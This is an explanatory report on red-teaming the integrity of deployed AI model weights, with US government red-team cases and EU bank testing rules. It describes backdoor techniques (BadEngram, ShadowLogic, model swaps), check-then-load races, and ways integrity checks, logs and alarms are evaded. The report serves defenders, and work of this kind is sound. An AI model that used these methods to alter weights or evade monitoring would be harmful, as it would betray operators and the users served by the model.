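# Red-team testing of deployed AI systems and how often to test the integrity of their weights

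## What red teams test in a deployed AI system

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, imitating a particular adversary, to find out whether the defences work. Computer security teams have worked this way for decades. Now that governments and companies use large AI models, red teams can also target a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Someone who changes the weights of a running model can change its behaviour for any user it serves. For example, a coding assistant could start to write exploitable bugs for one chosen customer while working normally for everyone else. An integrity control is any measure that prevents or reveals unauthorised changes to the weights, and a red team that tests AI infrastructure tries to get past these controls undetected.

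Integrity means that weights, code and settings have not changed without authorisation. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read them. A thief who copies the weights breaks confidentiality but not integrity. An employee can break integrity by overwriting one file without permission, even if nothing is leaked. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper on tampering with advanced models, argues that integrity gets too little attention, while work on theft is at least under way. Consistent with this, the deployment page of *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, lists six controls for model weights, mostly encryption and access limits, and maps all six to model theft. Encryption hinders tampering by outsiders but does little against an insider who holds the key and can decrypt a file, change it and encrypt it again.

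How much testing a system needs depends on what happens if it fails. A high-criticality system is one whose compromise could cause severe harm to life, essential services or national security. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) uses a similar term in an annex headed "Sectors of high criticality". *Cybersecurity of Critical Sectors*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists energy, transport and digital infrastructure among these sectors. NCSC Ireland's chart *NIS 2 Sectors in scope* separates them from "other critical sectors" such as food and postal services. But the directive classifies sectors and organisations, so it is a poor guide to how critical a single system is. A hospital's canteen chatbot belongs to a listed sector but can fail without hurting anyone. A coding model can matter a great deal to the power companies whose software it writes, whatever sector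 its developer belongs to.

### From the approved checkpoint to the answer

Suppose an electricity grid operator uses a language model to advise its control room. An outside developer trained the model, and the operator's engineers run it on their own servers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) says that one team generally trains a model and another deploys it, which is one reason the second team needs some proof of what it has received.

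The path begins with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment, which the developer has approved for use. To identify the approved version, the developer computes its hash, a short value that a standard formula derives from a file and that changes if the file does. Under the common formula SHA-256, a file that contains only the word "hello" has a hash beginning 2cf24dba, while the hash for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash.

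Large models come as many files. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, therefore recommends a manifest, one list with the hash of every file. Whoever receives the model recomputes each hash from the files on disk and compares it with the list. The grid operator's comparison might look like this (invented values, eight characters each):

| File | Hash in the manifest | Recomputed hash | Result |
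|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights, part 1 | 7c1e09a4 | 7c1e09a4 | match |
| Base weights, part 2 | d05b3f18 | d05b3f18 | match |
| Adapter | 41aa96c2 | e8370d5b | changed |
| System prompt | 9f62b7e0 | 9f62b7e0 | match |
| Extra configuration file | none | 30c4d817 | not in the manifest |

The adapter is a small add-on set of weights that changes how the base model behaves. The system prompt is standing text the model receives before each user's question. The changed adapter and the unlisted file should each stop the model from loading. An operator who hashed only the base weights would have seen two matches and loaded the model.

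If the manifest sits in the same folder as the weights, an intruder who can replace one can replace the other, and the comparison may then miss the change. The developer therefore signs the manifest. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved a file, and verification fails if anyone changes the file afterwards.

A valid signature shows who approved the contents but not whether they are safe. Google (2023) acknowledged, while promoting signed models, that a signature cannot answer every question users have about a model. A developer who doesn't know that the training data was poisoned will sign the resulting model in good faith. An attacker can also alter the contents just before they are signed. According to *SI-7*, a page by the security vendor UpGuard, the software company Piriform put a valid signature on a program that intruders had already altered,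 because it had no check that could detect the change. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could likewise tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and it advises producers to sign as early as possible and again when they publish.

Next the signed checkpoint goes into storage, where an intruder, or an administrator with write access, could replace it with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap and worry about it more than about cruder damage, such as random noise, which shows up quickly as worse performance. Signature verification should catch a swap if the verifier also checks which model the signature covers. Otherwise the attacker can substitute an older or weaker model that the same developer signed. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how weights reach the servers that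 run them, describes a policy that ties verification to the model's name and, where available, its version. The design leaves open how recent a signature must be.

At release, the operator's staff decide that new files go live. This step is usually controlled by two-person approval, which means the release system will not deploy the files until two authorised people approve. Banerjee and Aarne want this before every production deployment, with an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. Two-person approval proves only that the approvals came from two accounts. One thief may control both accounts, or the second person may approve whatever the first one sends. There may also be an emergency procedure that bypasses approval, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls. A red team that starts with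 one engineer's account, an arrangement known as assumed access, would try to exploit each of these weaknesses.

The two approvers also need to know that the package they are reviewing covers everything that affects the model's output. Two recent attacks exploit packages that are incomplete. *BadEngram* (2026) plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen, in models with a separate memory component. The attack can work entirely through the few blocks of weights that blend the memory into the rest of the computation, so checking only the memory table would miss it. In a trial on a full production checkpoint, a signed manifest covering all the files identified exactly the six blocks that the attack had changed. *ShadowLogic* (2025) hides the backdoor in the computational graph, which specifies the operations the model runs and their order. The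 weights don't change, so their hashes still match. The remedy is to hash or sign the graph as well. The system prompt also needs to be hashed or signed, because a substituted prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model.

Model files can also be changed between the integrity check and loading. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a design in which software verifies the files once, at start-up, and leaves them on a disk volume that several programs share. A malicious helper program, or an operator with the right to run commands there, could change the files after the check and before they are used. Giving the model server read-only access reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the loader reads the files into memory once,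 checks the hashes of those bytes, and builds the model from the same bytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a system that does the hashing on the accelerator, the chip that runs the model, and does not load a model that fails the check. However, the loader in the paper's sample code appears to check the file at a given location and then open that location again, so a red team would try to change the file between those two steps.

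Once the weights are in accelerator memory, a hash of the file on disk can no longer verify what is running. The relevant control is attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code or data it has loaded. The grid operator can refuse to send any question to a server until its statement matches the expected software. Attestation proves what the hardware measured at that moment. It doesn't show whether the software has flaws, or whether anything the hardware did not measure has changed since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically comparing the model in service with reference hashes, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. RAND also lists integrity verification for both the deployment and operating phases. Practice seems to lag behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* cites a prototype for continuous re-checking and leaves the rest to future work.

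The last part of the path runs through the serving code, which passes questions to the model and returns its answers, and a router, which chooses the model that replies. An attacker who controls the router can send the control room's questions to another model without changing any file on the approved server. One defence is to sign and attest the serving code. Another is to collect evidence of how each answer was produced, but *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, shows that this evidence is still limited. One method, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that a given model computed a given answer. It works for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof takes just under 15 minutes, which is too long for a control room. TOPLOC, a lighter method that also needs the provider's cooperation, records a kind of hash of the model's intermediate calculations,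 which a verifier can use to detect a changed model or prompt.

A customer acting alone can use model equality testing, which compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the reference weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical distortion about three times in four. It is useful for detecting a wholesale substitution of the model, but it would miss a backdoor that does not affect answers to the sampled prompts. A customer without a copy of the weights can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones.

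Logs cover the whole path. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, gives the standard definition of an audit log as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed what and which operations they performed. In a tamper-resistant log, nobody can delete or rewrite an entry without leaving a trace. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes one such log, which accepts only additions and records every signing event, so a developer who watches it can spot a signature that nobody on the team made. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes similar ledgers for checkpoints and answers. Each ledger is a tree of hashes in which changing any record changes the value at the top, and the server looks up each model in the ledger when loading it.

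Such a ledger shows that the recorded entries have not changed, but it cannot show events that were never recorded. The proposal therefore depends on the server logging every message correctly. This is why a red team finishes an exercise by looking for its own steps in the defenders' logs and asking whether anyone read them.

### Kinds of test

Several activities are called testing, and they check different things about the same control. For two-person approval at the grid operator, an automated check is a script that confirms the system recorded two approvals for every release. An audit compares evidence with a stated requirement, so an auditor might pick twenty releases and ask for the paperwork. Either can find no problems even when an attacker can bypass the control.

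A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed scope. A University at Albany glossary (2019) describes evaluators who mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network. At the grid operator, the testers might spend two weeks on the release system and hand over a list of flaws.

A red team works toward a goal rather than filling a list. The goal might be to get an altered adapter to answer the control room's questions before anyone notices, and the team may never touch the release system if the storage server offers an easier way. It imitates a particular attacker, from an amateur to a well-funded state, and usually tries to avoid detection, so the exercise tests the people who watch the alarms as well as the alarms. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology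 (NIST) adds that the team should also demonstrate what works for the defenders. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together openly, running the same attack several times and adjusting the detection until it fires. This improves the alarms faster, but it cannot show whether the night shift would have noticed the attack.

All of these differ from what most people in AI mean by red teaming, which is prompting a model to see whether it will produce harmful output. Prompting tests how the approved weights behave, while an integrity test checks whether the weights in service are the approved ones. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still run on a server where any engineer can overwrite its weights, and securing the weights does not stop a model from giving dangerous instructions.

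Cyber red teams and AI red teams have little contact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since companies rarely publish what their testers did. Still, the pattern supports the paper's main argument that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI, so a team that tests only the model or only the software does not imitate them properly. Some researchers object that AI flaws differ in kind and need their own institutions. That may be right for harmful output, but the argument is weaker for weights, which are stored in files on servers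 like any other data until they run. A red team that has managed to swap a model needs both kinds of work, because someone then has to prompt the new model to learn whether ordinary monitoring would detect the change in its answers.

### How often a control runs, and how often someone tests it

How often a control runs, such as a script that compares hashes, is easy to confuse with how often somebody checks that the control works. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, separates the two. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)*, a page from the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, reproduces the rule that an organisation must set frequencies for monitoring and, separately, for assessing whether its controls are effective.

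Suppose that the grid operator compares hashes every hour. An engineer then sets the script to skip the adapter folder, because routine updates keep setting off false alarms. The hourly checks still pass, and running them every minute would not reveal the fault. The operator can find it by altering an adapter on purpose and seeing whether an alarm follows, but if this test happens only once a year, the fault can last for almost a year.

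Such a deliberate, harmless and authorised change is a seeded test. The catalogue has a similar test for antivirus tools, which FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* also reproduces. Testers introduce known benign code, then verify that the tool detects it and that an incident report follows. Reporting matters for weights too, since an alarm doesn't protect them unless it reaches someone. Banerjee and Aarne propose using known-malicious samples to test the filters that clean training data in the same way.

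FedRAMP requires the integrity check itself for Class C and Class D services, along with a general duty to verify that security functions operate correctly, but it does not include the benign-code test in any of its baselines. Few figures are available for how often to run either the integrity check or penetration tests. myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, an entry on an unofficial reference site, gives "at least monthly" as FedRAMP's value for the integrity check, but FedRAMP's own page now assigns no value. The catalogue leaves each organisation to set its own frequency for penetration tests.

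## US government red teams and what happened to their findings

US government red teams have attacked ordinary computer networks since at least 1997, and some records of what happened afterwards are public. None of the cases below involved AI, but the same kinds of passwords and permissions protect model weights. If a red team finds that someone can overwrite the weights, they are no safer until someone fixes the problem.

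### Eligible Receiver 97

From 9 to 13 June 1997 the US military ran Eligible Receiver 97, its first large exercise in responding to an attack on its computer networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified briefing, describes two phases. In one, the attackers only simulated strikes on power and telephone systems, based on weaknesses the planners believed to be real. In the other, a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) actually broke into the military's own computers. Its targets included the National Military Command Center and the commands responsible for the Pacific, space, transport and special operations. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) describes a third phase of staged hostage-takings and a ship hijacking, which built on what the hackers had learned.

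The team used tools freely available on the internet to interrupt email, disrupt phone service, and delete and change data. Keith Abernethy, the team's chief targeting officer, later said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had done only about 30% of what it could have. He is not a neutral witness, but the Joint Chiefs also concluded that the military had little ability to detect or assess such attacks.

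They also found that there was no structure or process for coordinating the defence of the department's networks. In the words of an official history published by the National Security Archive, a research archive at George Washington University, "no one was in charge".

Technical repairs began quickly. The National Security Archive's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of slides from the weeks after the exercise, shows that the NSA had passed 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supports the military's shared networks. The NSA expected to finish compiling the rest by 1 August. Specialists were scheduled to visit the affected commands between 23 June and 3 July, and planners wanted red teams to test the recommended fixes in later exercises. The slides don't show whether these plans were carried out.

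The military took eighteen months after the exercise to reorganise its network defence, and a real attack came first. In February 1998 intruders broke into military computers through a well-known hole in the Solaris operating system, in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. The FBI traced it to two 16-year-old boys in California. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the attack confirmed what the exercise had found eight months earlier, that intrusion detection was insufficient and legal questions were unresolved. In July 1998 the chiefs ordered a new unit, the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which started work on 30 December with a planned staff of 24.

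The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) describes arguments during this process, including the Navy's resistance to a rule that would automatically give the task force authority over systems at a certain alert level. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* traces the command to this task force and names the exercise as one of the events that led to it.

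Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the task force. The official history credits both exercises and real events, which seems the safer reading because the department had known about the problem for a year before it ordered the task force's creation. Banerjee and Aarne now propose government-led exercises for AI, with intelligence agencies testing the infrastructure.

### SILENTSHIELD, 2023

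A quarter of a century later, in 2023, CISA ran a much longer test on a large civilian agency, which it has not named. The test was a SILENTSHIELD assessment, in which a red team imitates a foreign state's hackers for months without warning the defenders, then works with them openly. It lasted about eight months, and the red team spent the last three working with the defenders. US law allows CISA to look for vulnerabilities in a federal agency's systems with or without that agency's permission. CISA published its account in July 2024.

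The team started with no access to the network and got in through a web server with a known vulnerability, which the agency had failed to patch for three months. The team promptly told its trusted agents, the few insiders who knew about the test. The agency still took over two weeks to install the patch, and it never properly investigated the affected servers. In the meantime, someone published code for exploiting the vulnerability, and CISA learned that an unknown third party had exploited it.

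On the next server the team found old backup files that any user could read. One contained the hashed password of a privileged account, and the password was weak enough to guess from a common wordlist. The network also had a security scanner, whose account regularly logged in to each machine to look for vulnerabilities. A flaw in how the scanner ran one command let the team capture that account's password, which worked on every server in the Solaris part of the network.

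The team could not get from there into the Windows part, so it sent phishing emails and got in when one employee opened an attachment or link. It then found a password list that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two of the listed accounts had wide administrator rights, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years. The team then took control of the whole Windows network, including the most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection.

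The red team then used the agency's links with partner organisations to break into one of them. CISA notes that regular assessments and audits rarely test such routes, because of network ownership and legal agreements. The grid operator in the earlier example has a similar problem, because its testers may have no right to attack the servers of the developer that supplies its model.

Evidence of the intrusion was scattered across the agency being tested, although CISA's summary describes the red team as undetected throughout the covert phase. Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the original phishing file, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators investigated strange behaviour on the Solaris servers for weeks without telling the security operations centre, the group that responds to attacks. The red team watched them searching and moved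 its tools. One faulty tool sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in a single afternoon without causing concern. Forensic staff wrote a report on the first break-in, but they covered only the vulnerable servers. After five months, nobody at the agency had asked CISA whether the activity was part of a test.

The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days and kept quarantined files for 30, so records from the start of a five-month intrusion would be gone before it ended. Investigators also got the timeline of the breach wrong because they trusted file dates that the red team had altered. Someone who replaces a model's weights can reset the file's date just as easily. CISA's remedies for this finding include file integrity monitoring. The grid operator's hash comparison is an example of such monitoring.

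CISA lists sixteen findings and traces them to weak controls, poor handling of logs, fragmented teams, and detection that relied on known signs of attack. The tested agency's defenders were used to catching their own internal red team, and nearly all their detections failed against CISA's team, which had different habits. When they did find one of CISA's programs, they wrote a rule that caught similar copies but missed the other six families of tools. Similarly, an AI company that plants the same altered adapter in the same folder every month could end up with an alarm that works only for that adapter.

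The recommendations include dividing the network into segments, recording normal activity so that anything unusual stands out, and keeping discussion of an investigation off the compromised network. During the collaboration phase, CISA withheld details such as the names of the machines it had taken over, so that the agency's staff had to develop their own detections. CISA reports measurable improvements in response times but gives no figures. The assessed agency also rebuilt several server clusters from scratch and introduced a process for detecting and preventing unusual outbound connections. It was still planning changes to its identity management system.

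### The critical-infrastructure assessment, 2024

On 21 November 2024 CISA (2024) announced the results of another assessment, of a critical-infrastructure organisation at its request. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of about three months in which the team again started from outside, with no prior knowledge of the organisation's technology.

The team sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious files, but a security product the team did not know about stopped both. The team then found a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets a remote user run commands, and used it to get in. The shell was probably left over from an earlier programme in which outsiders looked for security flaws and reported them.

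Within a week the team had persistent access to four Linux servers. About a week later it had taken over a domain controller, a server that manages logins to the Windows network. Much of this depended on a shared drive that held the home folders of hundreds of users. The organisation had turned off a default protection to accommodate a few old systems, so anyone with full control of one connected machine could read and change every file on the drive. The team took 61 private login keys from it. If the drive had held model weights, the team could have copied or overwritten them.

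The team got into a database that feeds the industrial equipment's monitoring dashboards. It also opened a control interface but did not explore it further because time was running out. It did not reach the equipment.

These defenders did much better than those at the federal agency, but they had help from CISA, which considered the web shell so dangerous that it officially reported it to them. They began hunting after that notice. They took the website offline but left the server running, and they didn't declare an incident for another week. Over the following weeks they cut off most of the red team's access. They caught one intrusion because someone was using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusual durations. Eventually the red team and the trusted agents asked them to stop blocking and only report what they saw, so that the exercise could continue.

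The defenders largely missed what the team did on the Windows network. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how well they could search for intruders after a warning than of whether they would have noticed a real one. Any red team that finds a dangerous vulnerability faces this trade-off, because not reporting it preserves the test but leaves the vulnerability open to others.

In the second phase the team carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response. In one, simulated ransomware appeared on nine people's computers. Two reported it, five probably just restarted their machines, and one kept closing the program and carried on working.

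CISA attributes the results to overreliance on security software on individual machines, staff who needed more training and resources, and managers who underestimated a known risk. It recommends separating public-facing servers from the internal network, monitoring network traffic and older machines, managing identities centrally, replacing outdated software and protecting stored keys. It also praises the organisation's strong password policy. The team could not crack any of the 115 passwords it tried for service accounts, which are accounts that programs use.

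### The follow-up audit and the supply of testers

Two published cases cannot show how often red teams succeed or how often their findings lead to repairs. CISA chose which cases to publish and wrote each account with the organisation it had tested. It may have preferred cases with more to teach, which would favour tests where the team got in. There is also no comparison group, so some repairs might have happened without the test. CISA says that its teams often gain access to Active Directory, the Windows system of accounts and permissions, and that few defenders can secure and monitor it well. This suggests that the two cases are not exceptional, but CISA's remark does not include a success rate.

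In 2020 the Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General issued a follow-up audit of what the military had done about vulnerabilities its own red teams had reported. One recommendation went to U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean. The auditors told it to rank every unmitigated vulnerability in the red teams' reports by risk, act immediately on the serious ones, and put any it could not fix straight away into an approved plan with milestones. This suggests that the command had neither fixed some of the reported vulnerabilities nor scheduled their repair.

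In June 2026, six years later, the government's oversight website still listed that recommendation and three others as open. The single recommendation covers all the vulnerabilities at Southern Command, so the number of open recommendations doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain. The recommendation's open status may reflect missing paperwork as well as missing repairs.

The other three recommendations concern the red teams themselves. The auditors wanted the Secretary of Defense to assign an organisation to work out how many teams and staff the department needed to meet requests for tests, and what training and tools they should have. Until somebody works out how many teams and staff are needed, the department has no sound basis for promising tests at a fixed frequency.

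A later summary by the Department of Defense OIG covers cybersecurity audits in general. As of August 2020, the department had closed 197 of 656 recommendations (30%), and the oldest of the 459 still open dated from 2011. These are auditors' recommendations rather than red-team findings, so the closure rate for red-team findings could be quite different. The summary also mentions an outdated plan of action, so a vulnerability listed in a plan is not necessarily being worked on.

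In 2025, CISA and one of its contractors publicly disagreed about cuts to the agency's red teams. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*, contract penetration tester Christopher Chenoweth wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had cut his entire red team and its support staff, over 100 people, and then a second team. CISA denied laying off its red team and said it had ended contracts to save money and avoid duplication. Both accounts can be true if the people who lost their jobs were contractors and CISA's own red-team employees stayed. Neither shows how much testing capacity remained. CISA as a whole had lost more than a third of its workforce by January 2026, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026), but this is only indirect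 evidence about the red team.

### From a finding to a working repair

Suppose a red team at the grid operator uses an engineer's account to overwrite an adapter on the storage server, and no alarm goes off. The team reports this as a finding. Several steps must follow before a working repair is in place, and the government cases failed at different steps.

Each finding needs someone who is responsible for it and has the authority to fix it. Otherwise, the storage team, the people who run the model and the security staff could each assume that one of the others is responsible. In 1997 no one in the military was responsible for defending its networks. The agency in SILENTSHIELD had divided responsibility for individual security tools among several groups, so its security centre could not quickly change the detection rules. Its defenders also did not monitor one type of network traffic because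 they believed their parent organisation was doing so.

The owner then looks for the root cause. Restoring the correct adapter reverses the change, but someone using the engineer's account could still make it again. Perhaps every engineer has write access because nobody set up separate roles. The owner also needs to find out why no alarm went off. For example, a script may skip the adapter folder. The federal agency stopped too early at this step, patching the web server without finding out what an intruder might already have done through it, and the red team kept its access.

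The repair also needs a deadline, based on how soon an attacker could exploit the fault. In SILENTSHIELD, the exploit code became public about two weeks after the team got in, and the agency needed roughly that long just to install a patch. If a repair has to wait, a named manager should accept the risk in writing until a fixed date, and the owner should add temporary protection. At the critical-infrastructure organisation, the security team had warned about the outdated software and management had accepted the risk. The security team got support for a web application firewall, which can block attacks on a website, only after an outside researcher exploited the software.

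The security team had set that firewall to monitoring mode, which doesn't block anything, so the original attack would still have worked. A retest would have revealed this, but an auditor who asked only whether the organisation had installed a firewall would have missed it. CISA concluded that the team either had no process for testing whether its fix worked or did not apply one properly.

During the same assessment, the organisation successfully fixed one problem. The red team created new accounts with administrator rights, which should have triggered an alert, but the alert was disabled. The organisation enabled it, the team repeated the action, and the trusted agents sent back a screenshot of the alert on their dashboard.

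Even an exact repeat of an attack can be too easy a test. In another of the 13 actions, the team tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, and a proxy server probably blocked it. The team then sent the data in 100-megabyte blocks, which got through. The grid operator should therefore retest with the original adapter and then vary the attack, for example with a smaller change, a different folder or another engineer's account.

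Finally, the owner looks for the same fault elsewhere. If one account can overwrite an adapter, others may be able to overwrite the base weights or the system prompt. In the critical-infrastructure network, the red team found 42 machines with the same risky login setting and needed only one of them to take over the domain, so fixing just that machine would have left 41 with the same setting. The federal agency did better with its service accounts, removing over 30% of them as unnecessary and changing the passwords of most of the others. The search should also cover anything the testers left behind, such as test accounts and altered files, so that an intruder does not find another forgotten web shell.

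Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, including vulnerability to images altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade. They recommend treating such weaknesses as classes, recording each specific attack separately, and adding layers of defence around the model. Such a finding stays open, and its owner needs a date for reviewing those defences. But an adapter that any engineer can overwrite is an ordinary access-control fault, which the grid operator can fix and then test with another attack.

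## Threat-led tests of European banks every three years

Since 17 January 2025, the largest banks in the European Union have had to undergo a red-team attack on their live systems at least once every three years. They must also give their supervisor a plan for fixing the weaknesses the attackers exploited. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation on how financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks, imposes these requirements and calls the exercise threat-led penetration testing.

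Articles 24 to 27 of the regulation, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set out the basic duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds technical standards on who must test, for how long and by what deadlines. These standards follow TIBER-EU, a method the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), is guidance rather than law, but following it helps a bank meet the legal requirements. The rules concern banking systems in general, not AI models, but the grid operator could use most of the method.

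### Firms, testers and the three-year limit

The technical standards list the firms that must test by default. These include banks that regulators have classed as systemically important; central securities depositories, which hold the records of who owns shares and bonds; and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in a trade. The list also covers the biggest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years. The authority can excuse a listed firm if the firm's importance or risk doesn't justify a test, and it can add other kinds of firms, such as crypto-asset companies. The ECB is the authority for the banks it classes as significant, and its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) describes a list of banks that the ECB updates every year.

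By default, a bank must be tested at least once every three years, but the authority may ask it to test more or less often, depending on its risk profile and circumstances. A bank can also volunteer for an extra test, but the ECB does not count it towards the cycle, so a bank that volunteers in 2026 could still face a compulsory test in 2027.

DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to test every system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year. These yearly tests can be much simpler than the threat-led ones. They can be, for example, vulnerability scans, source code reviews or ordinary penetration tests.

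Significant banks must hire outside testers for every test. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but they must hire outside testers for every third test. On a three-year cycle, nine years could pass between external tests. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. The threat intelligence provider must always be an outside company.

An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier assignments. It must also carry insurance against its own misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a bank that cannot find testers who meet these requirements may hire less qualified ones if it takes steps to reduce the added risk. The Commission evidently expected shortages, and the US military may face them too, since it has not determined how many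 red teams it needs.

### Scope by critical function

A test begins when the authority notifies the firm. The firm must submit a project plan and a code name within three months of the notification, and a document setting out the scope within six. A small control team inside the firm runs the test, and almost nobody else there knows about it. This team corresponds to the trusted agents in the CISA assessments.

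The firm sets the scope by starting from the services it provides to customers and other firms, such as settling payments, rather than from a list of its servers. It lists all its critical or important functions and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. The criteria include the effect of a failure on financial stability, how easily another firm could take over the function, and how many others depend on it. For each function in scope, the firm names the computer systems that support it, including those run by suppliers. Both the firm's management body and the authority must approve the scope document.

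Using this method, the grid operator would start with the job of keeping the network stable and trace every system the control room relies on to do it. These would include the model server, along with the adapter storage, the release system and the router, which an inventory of "AI systems" might leave out. The operator would also choose flags, the goals that the testers try to reach, and label each with the property it concerns. An integrity flag, for example, could be to get an answer from an altered adapter onto a control-room screen.

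The law lets a test cover "several or all" critical functions, so a function left out of one test can go six years without a full simulated attack. Requiring a written reason for each exclusion makes it harder to leave such a gap by accident.

The rules also cover the links between organisations, which routine assessments rarely test, according to CISA. Under DORA, a contract for a service that supports a critical function must require the supplier to take part in these tests and cooperate fully. If a test could harm a supplier's other customers, several financial firms may run a pooled test of that supplier, led by one of them. At least one attack scenario in a pooled test must include the supplier's systems. A similar clause in the grid operator's contract would let its testers examine the developer's signing and publishing process.

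### From threat intelligence to the covert attack

The threat intelligence provider spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that resemble the firm's own and details posted online by employees that an attacker could use. It uses these findings to propose scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three.

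The provider's report must include at least one scenario that compromises the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one confidentiality. A bank therefore cannot test only for theft, which is the only threat that much guidance on model weights covers. One of the selected scenarios may be based on a possible future threat instead of a known attacker. The grid operator could use this option to test a model swap, even if no group known to target power companies has yet attempted one.

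The attack itself must last at least 12 weeks. The Commission set this minimum, based on experience with TIBER-EU, to give testers enough time to go through every stage of an attack and reach their flags. CISA's 2024 assessment took about as long, and its team still ran out of time at an industrial control interface, so 12 weeks is not long for a complex target.

The testers report to the control team and the authority's test managers at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can spend the remaining time on the next stage. This amounts to assumed access granted partway through the test. The final report must list every leg-up, because a team that was given an engineer's account has not shown that it could have stolen one.

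If an employee detects the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue while keeping the test secret. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens serious disruption. As a last resort, and with the authority's agreement, the testers and defenders can continue together in a limited purple-teaming exercise. That time counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a test can meet the minimum even though the defenders knew about part of it.

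The tests run on production systems, which serve real customers. The Commission acknowledges that a test could crash critical systems, interrupt services, or lose, alter or expose data. The control team must assess these risks beforehand, including the risk that the systems are not fully restored afterwards. Under the standards, testers may not make uncontrolled changes and must remove any backdoors and malware they installed.

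The argument for testing a live system despite the danger is that a copy may lack the forgotten accounts and disabled alarms that let an attacker in. But testing the integrity of a live model has a particular risk, because an altered adapter could give engineers bad advice during a fault. The grid operator's testers could instead install an adapter that behaves the same as the original but has a different hash. This would show whether the integrity control detects the change, but not whether anyone would notice a change in the answers.

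### Reports, repairs and the certificate

When the attack ends, the head of the control team tells the defenders that it took place. The red team has four weeks to submit its report, which covers both failed and successful attempts. The defenders have ten weeks from the end of the attack to submit theirs. For each step in the red team's report, they list what they detected and supply the matching log entries. This comparison should show any alarm that fired but nobody read.

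Within the same ten weeks, the two teams replay the attack together and hold a purple-teaming exercise on the weaknesses it revealed. They can also try things the testers had no time for. The replay is compulsory, so learning from the attack does not depend on whether the teams get along.

Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must describe the fault and its root cause, propose a repair with a priority and expected completion date, name the staff or department responsible, and explain the risk of doing nothing. The plan covers most of the steps at which repairs failed in the US government cases.

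The plan does not have to include a retest by the original attackers. Elsewhere, DORA requires firms to have internal methods for confirming that they have fully addressed all weaknesses, but it lets them choose the methods. A bank could decide from paperwork alone that a weakness was fixed, as the critical-infrastructure organisation might have done with its firewall, which wasn't blocking anything.

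The authority then issues an attestation once the test manager has confirmed that the test followed the rules, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025). In banking, an attestation is a supervisor's certificate, not a hardware statement about loaded software. It records the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and whether the testers were internal. It is meant to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test instead of demanding their own.

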